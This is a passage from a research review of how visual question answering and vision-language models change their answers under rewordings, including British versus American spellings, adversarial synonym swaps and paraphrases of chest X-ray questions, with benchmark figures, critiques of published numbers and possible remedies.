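The same researchers then proposed a training method called MANGO. A small extra network learns to alter the model's internal vectors for words and image regions so as to cause mistakes, while the main model learns to answer correctly despite the changes. MANGO also inserts blank tokens into questions at random, so the model trains on longer questions. It requires no paraphrases. With MANGO, the larger UNITER model answered 62.6% of questions correctly in all four wordings, a gain of only 1.7 percentage points.

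These scores make it possible to calculate how often the best model was inconsistent. The share of questions that a model gets right in at least one of four wordings is

4·CS(1) − 6·CS(2) + 4·CS(3) − CS(4)

The larger UNITER with MANGO answered 84.5% of questions correctly in at least one wording and 62.6% correctly in every wording. It therefore answered about 22% correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. For the smaller UNITER without MANGO, that share is about 27%.

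### Swapped order and longer lists of options

Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, generated their test questions from nearly 200 templates, filling in objects and attributes from existing descriptions of each photograph. They built both questions in every pair, so they knew exactly how the two differed. One test rewords the question, for example by replacing "What type of" with "Which sort of". Another only swaps the order of two things, for example by asking whether a black vehicle is "a truck or a van" instead of "a van or a truck". This test also includes questions with "and", such as whether a photograph contains both a banana and a camera.

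They tested six systems trained on GQA, a dataset whose questions are also computer-generated. The table shows how often each system gave the same answer to both questions, whether right or wrong.

| System | Pretraining | Same answer after rewording | Same answer after swapping order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | Word vectors only | 68.9% | 62.6% |
| BAN | Image features | 82.3% | 65.2% |
| MMBT | Image features and BERT | 81.7% | 58.6% |
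| VisualBERT | Text and images together | 83.6% | 60.8% |
| ViLBERT | Text and images together | 86.4% | 66.2% |
| LXMERT | Text and images together | 83.8% | 71.0% |
| People | | 96.6% | 98.8% |

Swapping the order of the options was harder for every system than rewording. Swapping introduces no new words, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain these failures. A model that favours the first or last option would produce them.

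MMBT starts from BERT's pretrained weights, yet it was no more consistent than BAN on rewordings and clearly less consistent when the order changed. Pretrained language knowledge may matter less here because the templates, like GQA itself, use a limited range of wordings. Pretraining helped more with human rewordings, which are more varied.

Jimenez and colleagues also report that LXMERT's accuracy fell from 62.4% on questions that named two options to 55.4% on questions that named three. People scored about 83% to 84% on both. But the two sets contain different questions, rather than the same questions with an option added, and a third option gives a model one more way to be wrong. LXMERT's consistency hardly differed between the sets (70.8% and 68.4%), so the number of options seems to have affected its accuracy more than its consistency.

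To check whether the tests were unreasonably hard, the team retrained LXMERT with 95,000 extra questions from the same templates, using different photographs. Consistency rose from 83.8% to 94.1% on rewordings and from 71.0% to 92.3% on swapped order, while accuracy on ordinary GQA questions stayed at about 70.6%. LXMERT could therefore learn to handle these wordings, but its usual training had not been enough.

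### Scrambled letters and missing articles

*BinaryVQA* (Borji, 2023) tested a different kind of change, using a dataset of 7,800 yes/no questions about 1,024 images. In one test, a program swapped two letters in a word of more than three letters, so that "Is there a person in the image?" became "Is there a peosrn in the image?" In another, it deleted every "a", "an" and "the".

| Model | Original questions | Articles removed | Letters swapped in one word |
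|---|---|---|---|
| Simple early baseline | 62.5% | 59.3% | 51.5% |
| Pythia | 72.1% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| OFA | 75.0% | 73.8% | 61.4% |

OFA was the leading model on VQA v2 at the time. Missing articles hardly affected it, but a single scrambled word lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points, to less than the roughly 63% a program would score by always answering "yes". Its accuracy fell to 53.5% with two scrambled words and 49.1% with three. Half of the questions have five words or fewer, so scrambling three can leave very little of a question intact.

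OFA's accuracy also fell on yes/no questions from VQA v2, so the harder images were not the cause. It normally scored above 90% on these questions, but scored 84.7% when letters were swapped in one word, 77.3% with two words and 65.5% with three. Borji argues that people often do not notice such changes, but reports no test of people on the scrambled questions.

These are misspellings, so the results don't show how models handle British spelling. Pretraining text often contains "colour" but hardly ever contains an error such as "colro". The two kinds of change are similar only for a model that learned its words entirely from questions containing neither form.

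### Do the remedies help with unfamiliar wordings?

Retraining on the four rules that Ribeiro and colleagues discovered removed most errors on those rules, but it was unclear whether it helped with anything else. The later remedies can also be compared by whether they helped with anything beyond what they targeted.

| Remedy | What it needs | Result on the kind of rewording used in training | Result on human rewordings |
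|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent steps (Whitehead and colleagues) | Lists of substitution rules and a module network | Both answers right: 68.8% → 74.4% | Consensus score +0.4, accuracy +0.7 |
| Paraphrases and altered images (Tang and colleagues) | Translation systems | Flip rate: 36.7% → 18.8% | Not reported |
| Template questions (Jimenez and colleagues) | The templates used in the test | Same answer: 83.8% → 94.1% | Not reported |
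| Cycle-consistent training (Shah and colleagues) | A question generator | Not reported | Accuracy +0.7 to +1.5 |
| Contrastive training (Kant and colleagues) | Translation systems and a sentence encoder | Not reported | Consensus score +1.63% |
| Pretrained language part in LXMERT (Jolly and Kapoor) | A large text collection | Does not apply | Accuracy +3.4 |

Only the first row gives both results for one remedy. XNM improved by 5.6 points on pairs made with the rules used in its training, but by only 0.4 on VQA-Rephrasings. Whitehead and colleagues call the smaller gain moderate and attribute it to the small substitutions that human rewordings also contain. A less generous reading is that the network mostly learned the substitutions it was trained on. The 5.6-point gain also includes antonyms, which VQA-Rephrasings is not designed to test.

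All the large improvements in the table were measured on kinds of change the models had seen in training. That may be good enough for a developer who knows which wordings users will type, since adding them to the training data takes few resources and does little harm elsewhere. For unknown wordings, pretraining has worked best so far, but it takes far more resources. This ranking is only approximate because the table compares different models.

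### Would any of this have fixed "colour"?

None of these studies reports separate results for British and American spelling, though VQA-Rephrasings contains some British spellings. In one published example, the original question asks whether "this harbor" caters to luxury yachts or fishing boats, and two of the three rewordings use "harbour". But those rewordings also change the rest of the sentence, so a wrong answer would not show that the spelling caused it. Shah and colleagues do not say how many British spellings the dataset contains.

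The published examples from the other datasets contain no British spellings. The CARETS examples use "color", as does Borji's list of question topics. Whitehead and colleagues print no substitution rules that swap one spelling of a word for another, though their full list may include some.

The design of two of the remedies would probably have excluded "colour". Whitehead and colleagues removed every rule containing a word outside the VQA vocabulary, to avoid testing only unknown words. Tang and colleagues heavily penalised paraphrases with unknown words. Both choices are sensible ways to avoid nonsense, but if "colour" was missing from the training questions, they would also have kept it out of the new ones. Cycle-consistent training has a similar limitation, because its generator learns to write questions from the same training questions.

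The translations used by Kant and colleagues could have introduced "colour" by accident, depending on which spelling the translation models used more often. A good sentence encoder should rate "What colour is the tray?" as nearly identical to the original question with "color".

Pretrained word vectors offer a simpler solution. Several of these models, including the BUTD that Tang and colleagues used, start with GloVe vectors, which represent a word based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. "Color" and "colour" appear near much the same words, so their vectors should be similar before VQA training begins. The Visual7W model did not start with pretrained vectors. Pretrained vectors help only if the developers include "colour" in the model's vocabulary, because a model that replaces the word with an "unknown" symbol can't use its vector.

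## How much do American and British spellings matter beyond the first experiment?

A change from "color" to "colour" has produced wrong answers in at least one other kind of visual model. Yu and Rieser (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, tested models for visual dialogue, in which a program answers a series of questions about one image. They wanted to know whether replacing one word of a question with a synonym could make a model answer wrongly. Some of the replacements were British spellings, although Yu and Rieser, like Ribeiro and colleagues, were not looking for spelling failures.

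A visual dialogue model receives the image, a caption, the earlier questions and answers, and a new question. It ranks 100 candidate answers, and the one at the top counts as its answer. Yu and Rieser attacked ten such models with two existing programs. The program they analysed most closely, BertAttack, works like this:

1. It deletes each word of the question in turn and checks how much the model's prediction changes, skipping words like "what", "is" and "how". The word with the largest effect becomes the target.
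2. The language model BERT proposes replacements that fit the rest of the sentence.
3. The program discards a replacement if it is a different part of speech, or if a sentence encoder gives the new question a similarity to the original below 0.5.
4. It tries the remaining replacements, most similar first, until the model's top answer is wrong.

Most questions are so short that the program has few words to choose from. In "What color is the plane?", only "color" and "plane" remain after common words are excluded. One model answered "White" to this question and "Not sure" to "What colour is the plane?"

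The answer "Not sure" is more informative than the tray model's "green", because the tray model had to pick one of four answers that were probably all colours. The dialogue model had 100 candidates and switched to one that names no colour, as one would expect if it no longer recognised what the question was about. But "Not sure" could answer almost any question, and this is a single example that Yu and Rieser picked as an illustration.

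### What the 34.9% measures

BertAttack succeeded 198 times against the model that had proved the most robust of the ten. Yu and Rieser sorted these successes by hand and asked three people to rate how natural each altered question was, from 1 (not understandable) to 5 (could have come from a native speaker). The counts in the third column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of change | Share of successes | Number | Average rating |
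|---|---|---|---|
| British vs. American English | 34.9% | 69 | 4.923 |
| Synonyms and near synonyms | 34.3% | 68 | 4.417 |
| Singular vs. plural | 19.7% | 39 | 3.974 |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 4.0% | 8 | 4.208 |
| Others | 7.1% | 14 | 3.452 |

The regional changes got nearly perfect ratings. Their successes are probably also the most likely to be real errors, because changing "color" to "colour", unlike changing "woman" to "girl", cannot change the right answer or make it unclear. People judged by majority vote that the original answer was still right for 86.4% of the altered questions, which leaves about 27 where the new wording may have had one of these effects.

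The 34.9% is the regional share of the successful attacks, not the rate at which the model failed on British questions. The 69 regional successes are 3.3% of the 2,064 validation items. The model was right about half the time, so if it had answered all 69 correctly before the change, they would be 6.7% of its right answers. The "colour" rule turned 2.2% of the Visual7W model's right answers wrong, but that figure covers one word and a different kind of search. Yu and Rieser do not report how many questions contained a word with a regional variant, or how often BertAttack tried a British spelling and failed. Without those counts, which would provide the most useful denominator, we can't tell whether the model failed on nearly every "colour" or on only a few.

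The search procedure also favours regional changes. It tries the most similar replacement first and stops as soon as one works, so if both "colour" and "shade" would have changed an answer, only "colour" is counted. The regional share also depends on the similarity threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the number of successes from 198 to 135. Spelling variants are the replacements most likely to pass a stricter threshold, and if all 69 regional changes did, their share would rise to 51% with no additional failures.

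The category of regional changes includes different words as well as different spellings. One of the two examples that Yu and Rieser give is "bathroom" and "restroom". They write that synonyms were the main type of attack, but their table lists one more success for regional changes. Moving one "restroom" into the synonyms would reverse the order. All the spelling changes among their published examples are from "color" to "colour", so the examples don't show whether "grey" or "centre" caused any errors.

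Even the total of 198 successes is hard to reconcile with the fall in the model's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.2%, which is a loss of only about 99 right answers on 2,064 questions. Yu and Rieser may have counted some changes to answers that were already wrong, or measured accuracy on a different set of questions. Either way, the 6.7% is best treated as an upper estimate.

The experiment is still good evidence that the Visual7W result was not a one-off, because a different team found the same spelling change among the cleanest failures with another dataset and another way of generating replacements. The team analyzed only the most robust model under one attack program, so weaker models may have had more such failures. For example, the model that used the image but not the earlier dialogue lost 18.0% of its accuracy under BertAttack, compared with 9.6% for the model in the table.

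### Training on web text supplies both spellings

The obvious explanation for the 2018 failure, that the model had seen "colour" rarely or never, does not carry over to models that learned from large parts of the web. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms, of which 1,538 are spelling pairs and 275 are pairs of different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". For each spelling pair, they calculated what share of the occurrences in a text collection were American, and then averaged over the pairs:

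| Pretraining collection | American spelling | British spelling |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| Dolma (mixed) | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1% | 24.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 27.1% |

American spelling dominates, but a quarter of a web-scale collection is still a lot of text. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, looked for documents in C4 that contain two or more words with regional spellings. They found 543 million pairs of such words, and both words had British spellings in 14.7% of the pairs, or about 80 million. By comparison, a model trained on the Visual7W questions would have seen "colour" a few hundred times at most.

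These averages weight every pair equally, however common the word is. Only about 41 of the 1,813 pairs follow the "color"/"colour" pattern, so the share for "colour" itself could be well above or below a quarter.

Language models also handle rare words differently from the Visual7W model, which gave each word its own entry. A tokeniser, which splits text into the units (tokens) a language model processes, can build any word from smaller pieces. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) describes the most common method, byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes (roughly, single letters) and repeatedly merges units that often occur together in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words become single tokens, but a spelling that never occurs in the sample can't. If a vocabulary lacked "colour", the tokeniser might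 split it into "col" and "our". The model would then have to learn what the combination means, but it would not receive an "unknown" symbol instead of the word.

Most tokenisers split British spellings slightly more often than American ones. Nayeem and Rafiei compared nine tokenisers, and eight of them needed between 2.9% and 5.4% more tokens for the British spellings. The exception was Velvet, from an Italian developer, where the difference slightly favoured British spelling and was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's tokeniser averaged 2.77 tokens per word for British spellings and 2.65 for American ones, or about one extra token for every eight British spellings. Length may explain part of this, since "colour" and "travelling" are each one letter longer than their American counterparts.

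Averages above two tokens per word also suggest that the list contains many long or uncommon words. A word as common as "colour" is probably a single token in most of these vocabularies, so the tokeniser would not put it at a disadvantage. Where a British form does take an extra token, a model trained on many thousands of examples of it has had ample opportunity to learn it. Wegmann and colleagues argue that models may perform worse on words split into several tokens, but their tests of meaning use typing errors and dialect grammar, and they do not test regional spelling separately.

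We can infer little about how a model handles British spellings from the country where its developer is based. StableLM-2 comes from a British company, but its tokeniser splits all 1,813 British forms exactly as GPT-4's does.

### Why a less probable question can get the same answer

Language models also find British forms less probable, even when the tokeniser treats both forms equally. Nayeem and Rafiei put each spelling pair into short, neutral sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". They then calculated the average cost per token,

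ℓ(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens in sentence x and wₜ is the token at position t. A higher cost means that the model considers the sentence less probable. To rule out the effect of splitting, they kept only pairs whose two sentences had the same number of tokens.

All ten models, from five families, assigned a lower probability to the British version in every pair. The average gap in log-probability per token was between 0.19 and 0.30 for the five base models, and between 0.23 and 0.42 for the versions trained further to follow instructions. This uniformity is surprising because the full list counts "aesthetic" as British and "esthetic" as American, although the restriction to equal token counts may have removed such cases.

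In a six-token test sentence, a gap of 0.2 per token adds up to 1.2, which makes the American version roughly 3.3 times (e^1.2) as probable as the British one. American spellings are about three times as common as British ones in most of the pretraining collections, so much of the gap in the base models is what one would expect if they had simply learned how often people use each spelling. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models misunderstand British spellings.

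More importantly, a VQA model does not have to predict the question. For an image x, a question q and an answer a, the probabilities multiply:

p(q, a | x) = p(q | x) · p(a | x, q)

Nayeem and Rafiei's measurement concerns the first factor, how probable the wording is. The model's answer depends on the second, how probable each answer is given the question. Suppose a model assigns "What colour is the tray?" a third of the probability it assigns the American version. It could still give "pink" a probability of 0.90 after one version and 0.89 after the other, and its answer would be the same. The experiment includes no questions, images or answers, so it can't show how often a British spelling changes an answer.

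Part of the same study suggests that the models treat the two forms as equivalent. Nayeem and Rafiei compared the models' internal representations of each pair of sentences using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. In the final layer, British and American versions had an average similarity of 0.989. The figure was 0.928 when they altered characters in the American sentence, and 0.814 for unrelated sentences. British spelling thus moved the representation about a sixth as far as altering characters did. The middle layers are less informative, because even unrelated sentences had a similarity of 0.997 there.

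Older techniques show a similar pattern. Nielsen and colleagues cite Nguyen and Grieve (2020), who found that the word vectors of British and American spellings are closer together than those of most informal spelling variants. This supports the idea that pretrained vectors would have helped the early VQA models with "colour".

The difference in spelling does have some effect on models. Nielsen and colleagues tested the language model T5 on sentences like "My preferred words are flavour, …, and tree" and measured which spelling it favoured for the missing word. It gave the British spelling an average probability of 61% after a British word, compared with 14% after an American word. A vision-language model with the same tendency might match its answer to the spelling of the question, which would make false flips between "gray" and "grey" more likely.

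### Evidence from search engines

The closest study to a direct test of regional spelling in a working system is on document search. *On the Effects of Regional Spelling Conventions in Retrieval Models* (Chari, MacAvaney and Ounis, 2023) used real search queries that contained regional spellings or terms, 173 of them British and 1,672 American. The collection searched, MS MARCO, leans American, much like C4. Of the documents with regional forms, 78% had only American ones and 22% only British ones.

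They used a program to convert queries and documents from one convention to the other, then compared the results. The table below gives the average scores for the British queries on four of the seven systems tested. A query scores 1 if the first relevant document is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place.

| System | Queries and documents both British | Both American | American queries, British documents |
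|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.067 |
| TaS-B | 0.311 | 0.325 | 0.242 |
| SPLADE | 0.366 | 0.358 | 0.309 |
| ColBERT | 0.339 | 0.328 | 0.262 |

Chari and colleagues conclude from the similarity of the first two columns that retrieval models generalise well across spellings despite their American-leaning training data. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because BM25 also does equally well in both columns. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query and cannot relate "color" to "colour", but in these columns the query and document spellings match. A neural model could also do equally well in both without representing the meaning of either word very well.

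The third column is a better test, because a system must connect the two spellings to do well. BM25 lost 64% of its score there, while the three neural systems lost between 15% and 23%, so the neural systems could make most of the necessary connections between British and American spellings, but not all. When Chari and colleagues did the reverse with the American queries, using British spellings to search American documents, the same three lost only 8% to 11%.

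Some of this loss may come from the conversion program, which turned "what is the main gases of mars" into "what is the main gasses of mars", which is not standard American spelling. The test is also harsher than real life, where relevant documents usually exist in both spellings. On the original, unconverted collection, all six neural systems scored higher on the British queries than on the American ones. The two sets contain different queries, so this does not show that British spelling helps, but it gives no sign of a serious handicap.

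Spelling affected the scores more than the rankings based on them. For British queries, ColBERT scored a relevant document higher in British spelling than in American spelling 91% of the time. As with prediction loss, spelling can affect a system almost every time without changing its results much.

### Would converting the spelling fix VQA?

Spelling normalisation converts all text to one convention before a model receives it. This looks like a very good fix for a model like the one trained on Visual7W. A program would change "What colour is the tray?" to "What color is the tray?", which the model already answers correctly. Answers would no longer flip between the two spellings, because the model would receive the same question either way. The model would not need retraining, and questions already in American spelling would not be affected. Word lists for this exist, including a public one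 with 1,706 pairs that Nielsen and colleagues used.

The results for search are more mixed than this reasoning suggests. Converting documents to British spelling to match the queries helped BM25, which found 93% of the relevant documents in its first thousand results instead of 87%. It made no significant difference to systems like ColBERT. But it harmed two neural models that re-order BM25's results. ELECTRA's score fell from 0.424 to 0.388, and monoT5's fell from 0.415 to 0.379. Chari and colleagues had expected matching spellings to help, and they leave the reason for these drops to future work. Conversion errors like "gasses" are one possible cause.

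For VQA, converting British questions to American spelling is safer than the reverse. British English often has two spellings where American English has one, as with "cheque" and "check" or "tyre" and "tire". Converting to American spelling merges them, and the rest of the question usually makes the meaning clear. Converting to British spelling requires working out whether "check" refers to a payment or a pattern on a shirt.

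Normalising spelling causes a problem with images that it does not cause in text search, because nobody can normalise the writing in a photograph. Suppose a sign reads "Town Centre" and a user asks which way the Town Centre sign is pointing. Conversion changes the name in the question to "Town Center", so the model has to match the two spellings, as in the third column of the search results, even though the user typed exactly what was on the sign. Leaving names and quoted words unconverted would avoid this.

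A word list also cannot safely be extended from spellings to vocabulary. "Pavement" means the footpath in British English and often the road surface in American English, so "What is on the pavement?" may have two different right answers for the same photograph. The program would need the asker's dialect to determine whether to replace the word.

Normalising answers when marking a test carries much less risk, since it does not affect what the model receives. Strict marking is a known problem in VQA. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) reports that exact matching agreed with human judgement on only 68% of answers to its detailed questions, and that in every disagreement exact matching rejected an answer that a person would accept. It is unknown how many of those answers involved regional spelling, but treating "gray" and "grey" as the same answer does no harm.

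Converting the spelling of questions is therefore an easy and sensible fix for an older task-specific model, though it would not help with "Which" or "What's". It may well be unnecessary for a vision-language model trained on millions of examples of both spellings, so a developer should first check whether spelling changes the model's answers.

### Dialect words cause more trouble than spelling

Some studies report much larger effects for "British English" or "dialect", but these involve differences in vocabulary or grammar rather than spelling. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models that generate images or videos from a written prompt. They replaced one word in the prompt with a dialect equivalent, such as "eggplant" with the Indian English "brinjal", and measured how much less closely the output matched the intended scene. People's ratings fell by up to 38.6% for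 image models and 48.2% for video models.

British English lowered scores the least. On short prompts, the image models' automatic scores fell by 4% to 11% with British words, compared with 23% to 47% with Indian English words. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because British English is better represented in training data. Their British examples are pairs of different words, like "bathroom" and "loo". "Colour" should be easier than "loo" because it shares most of its letters with "color" and appears in nearly all the same contexts. The image models also had to draw a picture, whereas a model answering a question about a picture can use the picture to help work out an unfamiliar word.

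Studies of text-only models mostly change the grammar. *Trans-EnV* (2025) rewrote six benchmarks into 38 varieties of English and found that performance fell by up to 12.5% for regional dialects and up to 46.3% for the English of non-native speakers. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that when multiple-choice questions were put into Indian English, models got wrong between 9% and 19% of those they had originally answered correctly. Because this figure leaves out questions the models originally got wrong, almost any rewording would have produced some loss. Many speakers of Indian English use British spelling, but these results cannot show whether spelling contributed to the loss.

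### No direct test on current vision-language models

No published study appears to have changed only the regional spelling of questions to a current vision-language model and counted how many answers changed. The closest studies vary other things. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model reword the questions and translate them into 11 languages, with a request to answer in English. Some of the rewordings may have contained British spellings, but the study has no separate condition for them.

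*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) comes even closer, because it asks vision-language models about the colours of objects in eight wordings, from "What color is this…?" to "Can you tell me the color of…?", but all eight use the spelling "color". A ninth wording with "colour" would have taken one more line of code and given the first direct measurement of the effect of spelling.

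Indirect evidence suggests that the choice of spelling would have a small effect. Both spellings appear many times in these models' training data, the models' language components represent the two forms almost identically, and smaller neural search models usually match one to the other. But this evidence all comes from text, and it doesn't rule out occasional changes of answer when a model scores two answers almost equally.

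## Do current vision-language models change their answers when a question is reworded?

Yes, they change their answers often enough to matter. In studies from 2025 and 2026, a single rewording usually changed between 3% and 23% of a vision-language model's answers, and several rewordings together changed more. These studies mostly tested small open models, many of them on medical images, and did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

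### Ten rewordings of each question

Rosenfeld and colleagues instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to reword each question ten ways without changing its meaning. They used four benchmarks and several open vision-language models, but they give detailed results on rewording only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the NaturalBench benchmark. Each NaturalBench question is paired with two photographs that have different right answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the picture. In one example, the model answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

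Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every version of 67% of the questions, while at least one rewording changed its answer to the other 33%. Random sampling was turned off, so it can't explain these changes. UNITER, the best older model, answered about 22% of questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. This doesn't show that Qwen2.5-VL-7B is less consistent, because UNITER was tested on only four wordings per question and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested on NaturalBench, which is designed to be difficult.

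The team does not describe any human check of the rewordings, so some of the 33% may be reasonable answers to questions whose meaning had changed. Some NaturalBench questions include their answer options in the text, so a careless rewording could also have dropped or swapped an option.

The abstract lists GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash among the models that fail under "harmless rephrasings", but the published figures for these two cover only changes to the image. Shifting the image sideways by up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer at least once on 19% of images, and Gemini's on 17%. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models.

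*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* gives figures for questions about colours, which are closer to the tray example. It tests seven rewordings of "What color is the …?" In three smaller models, each rewording changed the answer about 6% of the time on average, and at least one of the seven changed it in 18% of cases. In a larger model, InternVL-26B, each rewording changed the answer 20% of the time on average. That model did worst on "Can you tell me the color of the …?" and "Describe the color of the …", which invite a reply that starts with "Yes" or "The" rather than a colour, so part of the drop may come from the form of the answer. The study is about conflicts between what a picture shows and what a model learned in training, and ordinary pictures may cause fewer changes.

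### Are consistent answers more likely to be right?

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. It did better on the questions where its answer never changed:

| Changes that left every answer the same | Share of questions | Accuracy on these questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewordings | 67% | 85% |
| 27 small changes to the image | 71% | 88% |
| Translations into 11 languages | 61% | 87% |
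| All of these | 43% | 91% |

This link is to be expected, because an answer that scores far above the alternatives is both more likely to be right and less likely to change when the question is reworded.

The link between stable answers and correct ones is useful but not very strong. For the overall accuracy to be 78.7%, the model must have answered about 66% of the unstable questions correctly. If 15% of the stable answers were wrong, these errors make up 10% of all answers and nearly half of all mistakes. Rewording a question ten times and looking for disagreement would miss all of them.

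The model's confidence in an answer also only weakly predicts whether the answer will stay the same when the question is reworded. Confidence had a correlation of 0.76 with stability under image changes, but only 0.28 under rewordings. Many of the answers that change under rewording may therefore be ones the model gave with high confidence.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then tested whether the stability of small models could predict when a larger one would be right. For each question, they recorded which kinds of change had altered the small models' answers. They trained a linear classifier on three quarters of the questions to predict from this record whether Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly, and tested it on the rest. Gemini was right on 82% of the questions overall. The classifier could pick out about 36% of the questions on which Gemini was right 92% of the time. Gemini's own confidence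 scores reached the same precision only for a group about half that size.

The classifier could help people who use a commercial model that does not output its confidence, but it must be trained on questions with known answers. It finds answers that are probably right rather than particular errors. Because it combines stability under image changes and text changes, the result doesn't show how much the rewordings contributed.

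### Flips on chest X-rays

The largest body of evidence on rewording comes from medicine. Sadanandan and Behzadan's benchmark, *PSF-Med*, has 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Valencia and Hanoi, with 92,856 rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini removed any that it judged could change the yes/no answer for some chest X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 91.6% of a sample of these judgements.

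A changed answer matters more in medical VQA than in most other VQA. A model that calls a jet "gray" and then "silver" may be right both times. But if a model answers "yes" and then "no" to two wordings of the same question about a collapsed lung, one answer must be wrong, and the two could lead to opposite treatment decisions. A doctor who asks only once would not know that rewording the question could change the answer.

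The main results give the share of rewordings that changed the answer:

| Model | Boston | Valencia | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | Not usable | 12.4% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5-mini (500 hardest questions) | 19.3% | 8.7% | 11.8% |
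| Claude Haiku 4.5 (500 hardest questions) | 22.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

The last two are general-purpose models. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested them only on questions that had caused the most flips in other models, so their flip rates can't be compared with those of the other models.

Other figures in the same paper conflict with this table. An appendix puts MedGemma-27B's flip rate at 8.1% in Boston and 9.9% in Valencia, and MedGemma-4B's at 15.6% and 42.4%. If these are shares of questions with at least one flip, they should be higher than the table's shares of rewordings, but for the 27B model they are lower. The paper is therefore good evidence that flips are common in medical models, but not for any particular model's rate.

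How often answers changed depended heavily on the kind of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Rearranging the sentence changed 10% to 15%, and changing how the question asks about presence, such as from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", changed 25% to 35%. A regional spelling is a milder change than a synonym, so it would probably change even fewer answers, although *PSF-Med* does not test this.

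Low flip rates can also have a bad cause. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer as before to 85% of the questions, compared with 66% for MedGemma-4B. When they substituted another patient's X-ray, the 27B model changed 20% of its answers and the 4B model 31%. The larger model may be more consistent in some of the tests partly because it relies less on the picture. (An unchanged answer after a swap is not always a fault, since both patients may be free of the disease in question.)

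### A cause inside one model

To find out why answers flip, Sadanandan and Behzadan examined 158 clear cases in MedGemma-4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal state into a small number of active "features" out of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. The analysis had three main steps:

1. They compared the active features for the original question and its rewording, halfway through the model. Feature 3818 often changed more than almost any other.
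2. They varied the wording to see what activated it. "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" gave a value of 342, and "Any evidence of X here?" gave 68. "Is cardiomegaly present?" gave 312, and "Big heart?" gave 23. The feature seems to respond to formal style rather than to a particular word.
3. They removed the feature's change from the model's state and checked whether the original answer came back.

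If x is the model's state for the rewording, Δf the change in the feature's value, and d the direction that the feature adds to the state, the third step computes

x_patched = x − Δf · d

This recovered an average of 45% of the lost difference between the "yes" and "no" scores, and fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips. Under this explanation, formal questions make the model more cautious and so more likely to answer "no", while casual ones make it more likely to answer "yes".

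The third step is good evidence that the feature causes some of the flips, because the researchers intervened on it instead of only observing a correlation. But it leaves most flips unexplained, and some of the published examples don't fit the account. For example, the model answered "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and "yes" to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" These questions may not mean exactly the same thing, though. Atelectasis is a collapse of lung tissue, but elsewhere the benchmark uses "collapsed lung" for a pneumothorax, which is air around the lung.

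Setting Feature 3818 to zero for every question reduced the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Doing the same to an unrelated feature had almost no effect.

The team also tried a simpler remedy, a program that rewrites questions as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" Like converting British spellings to American ones, this should in principle eliminate flips, but the flip rate fell only to 12.4%. The program recognises 14 findings and leaves other questions unchanged, so it must often have failed to turn two versions of a question into the same sentence.

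Retraining worked better. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a small trainable addition to layers 15 to 19 of the model, which surround the layer where the feature is strongest. On 158 questions with known answers, it cut the flip rate from 14.6% to about 4.4%. The training had to reward both consistency and accuracy, because when it rewarded only consistency, the model learned to give every question the same answer.

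General-purpose models can contradict themselves in similar ways. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) gives the example of a street scene with fewer people than cars. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "No" when asked whether there were more people than cars, but chose "greater" when asked whether the number of people was greater or less. A model with consistency training answered both questions correctly.

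### Tests that change more than the wording

Some robustness studies that could be mistaken for tests of rewording change something else. *DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2024) varies the instructions around the question, the answer options, the output format and the number of correct answers, but keeps the question's wording the same.

When models answered in ordinary text, their accuracy varied across three versions of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 1 to 11 percentage points. The versions were a standard exam prompt, a prompt to imagine being a student, and a factual description of the task, all containing the same information.

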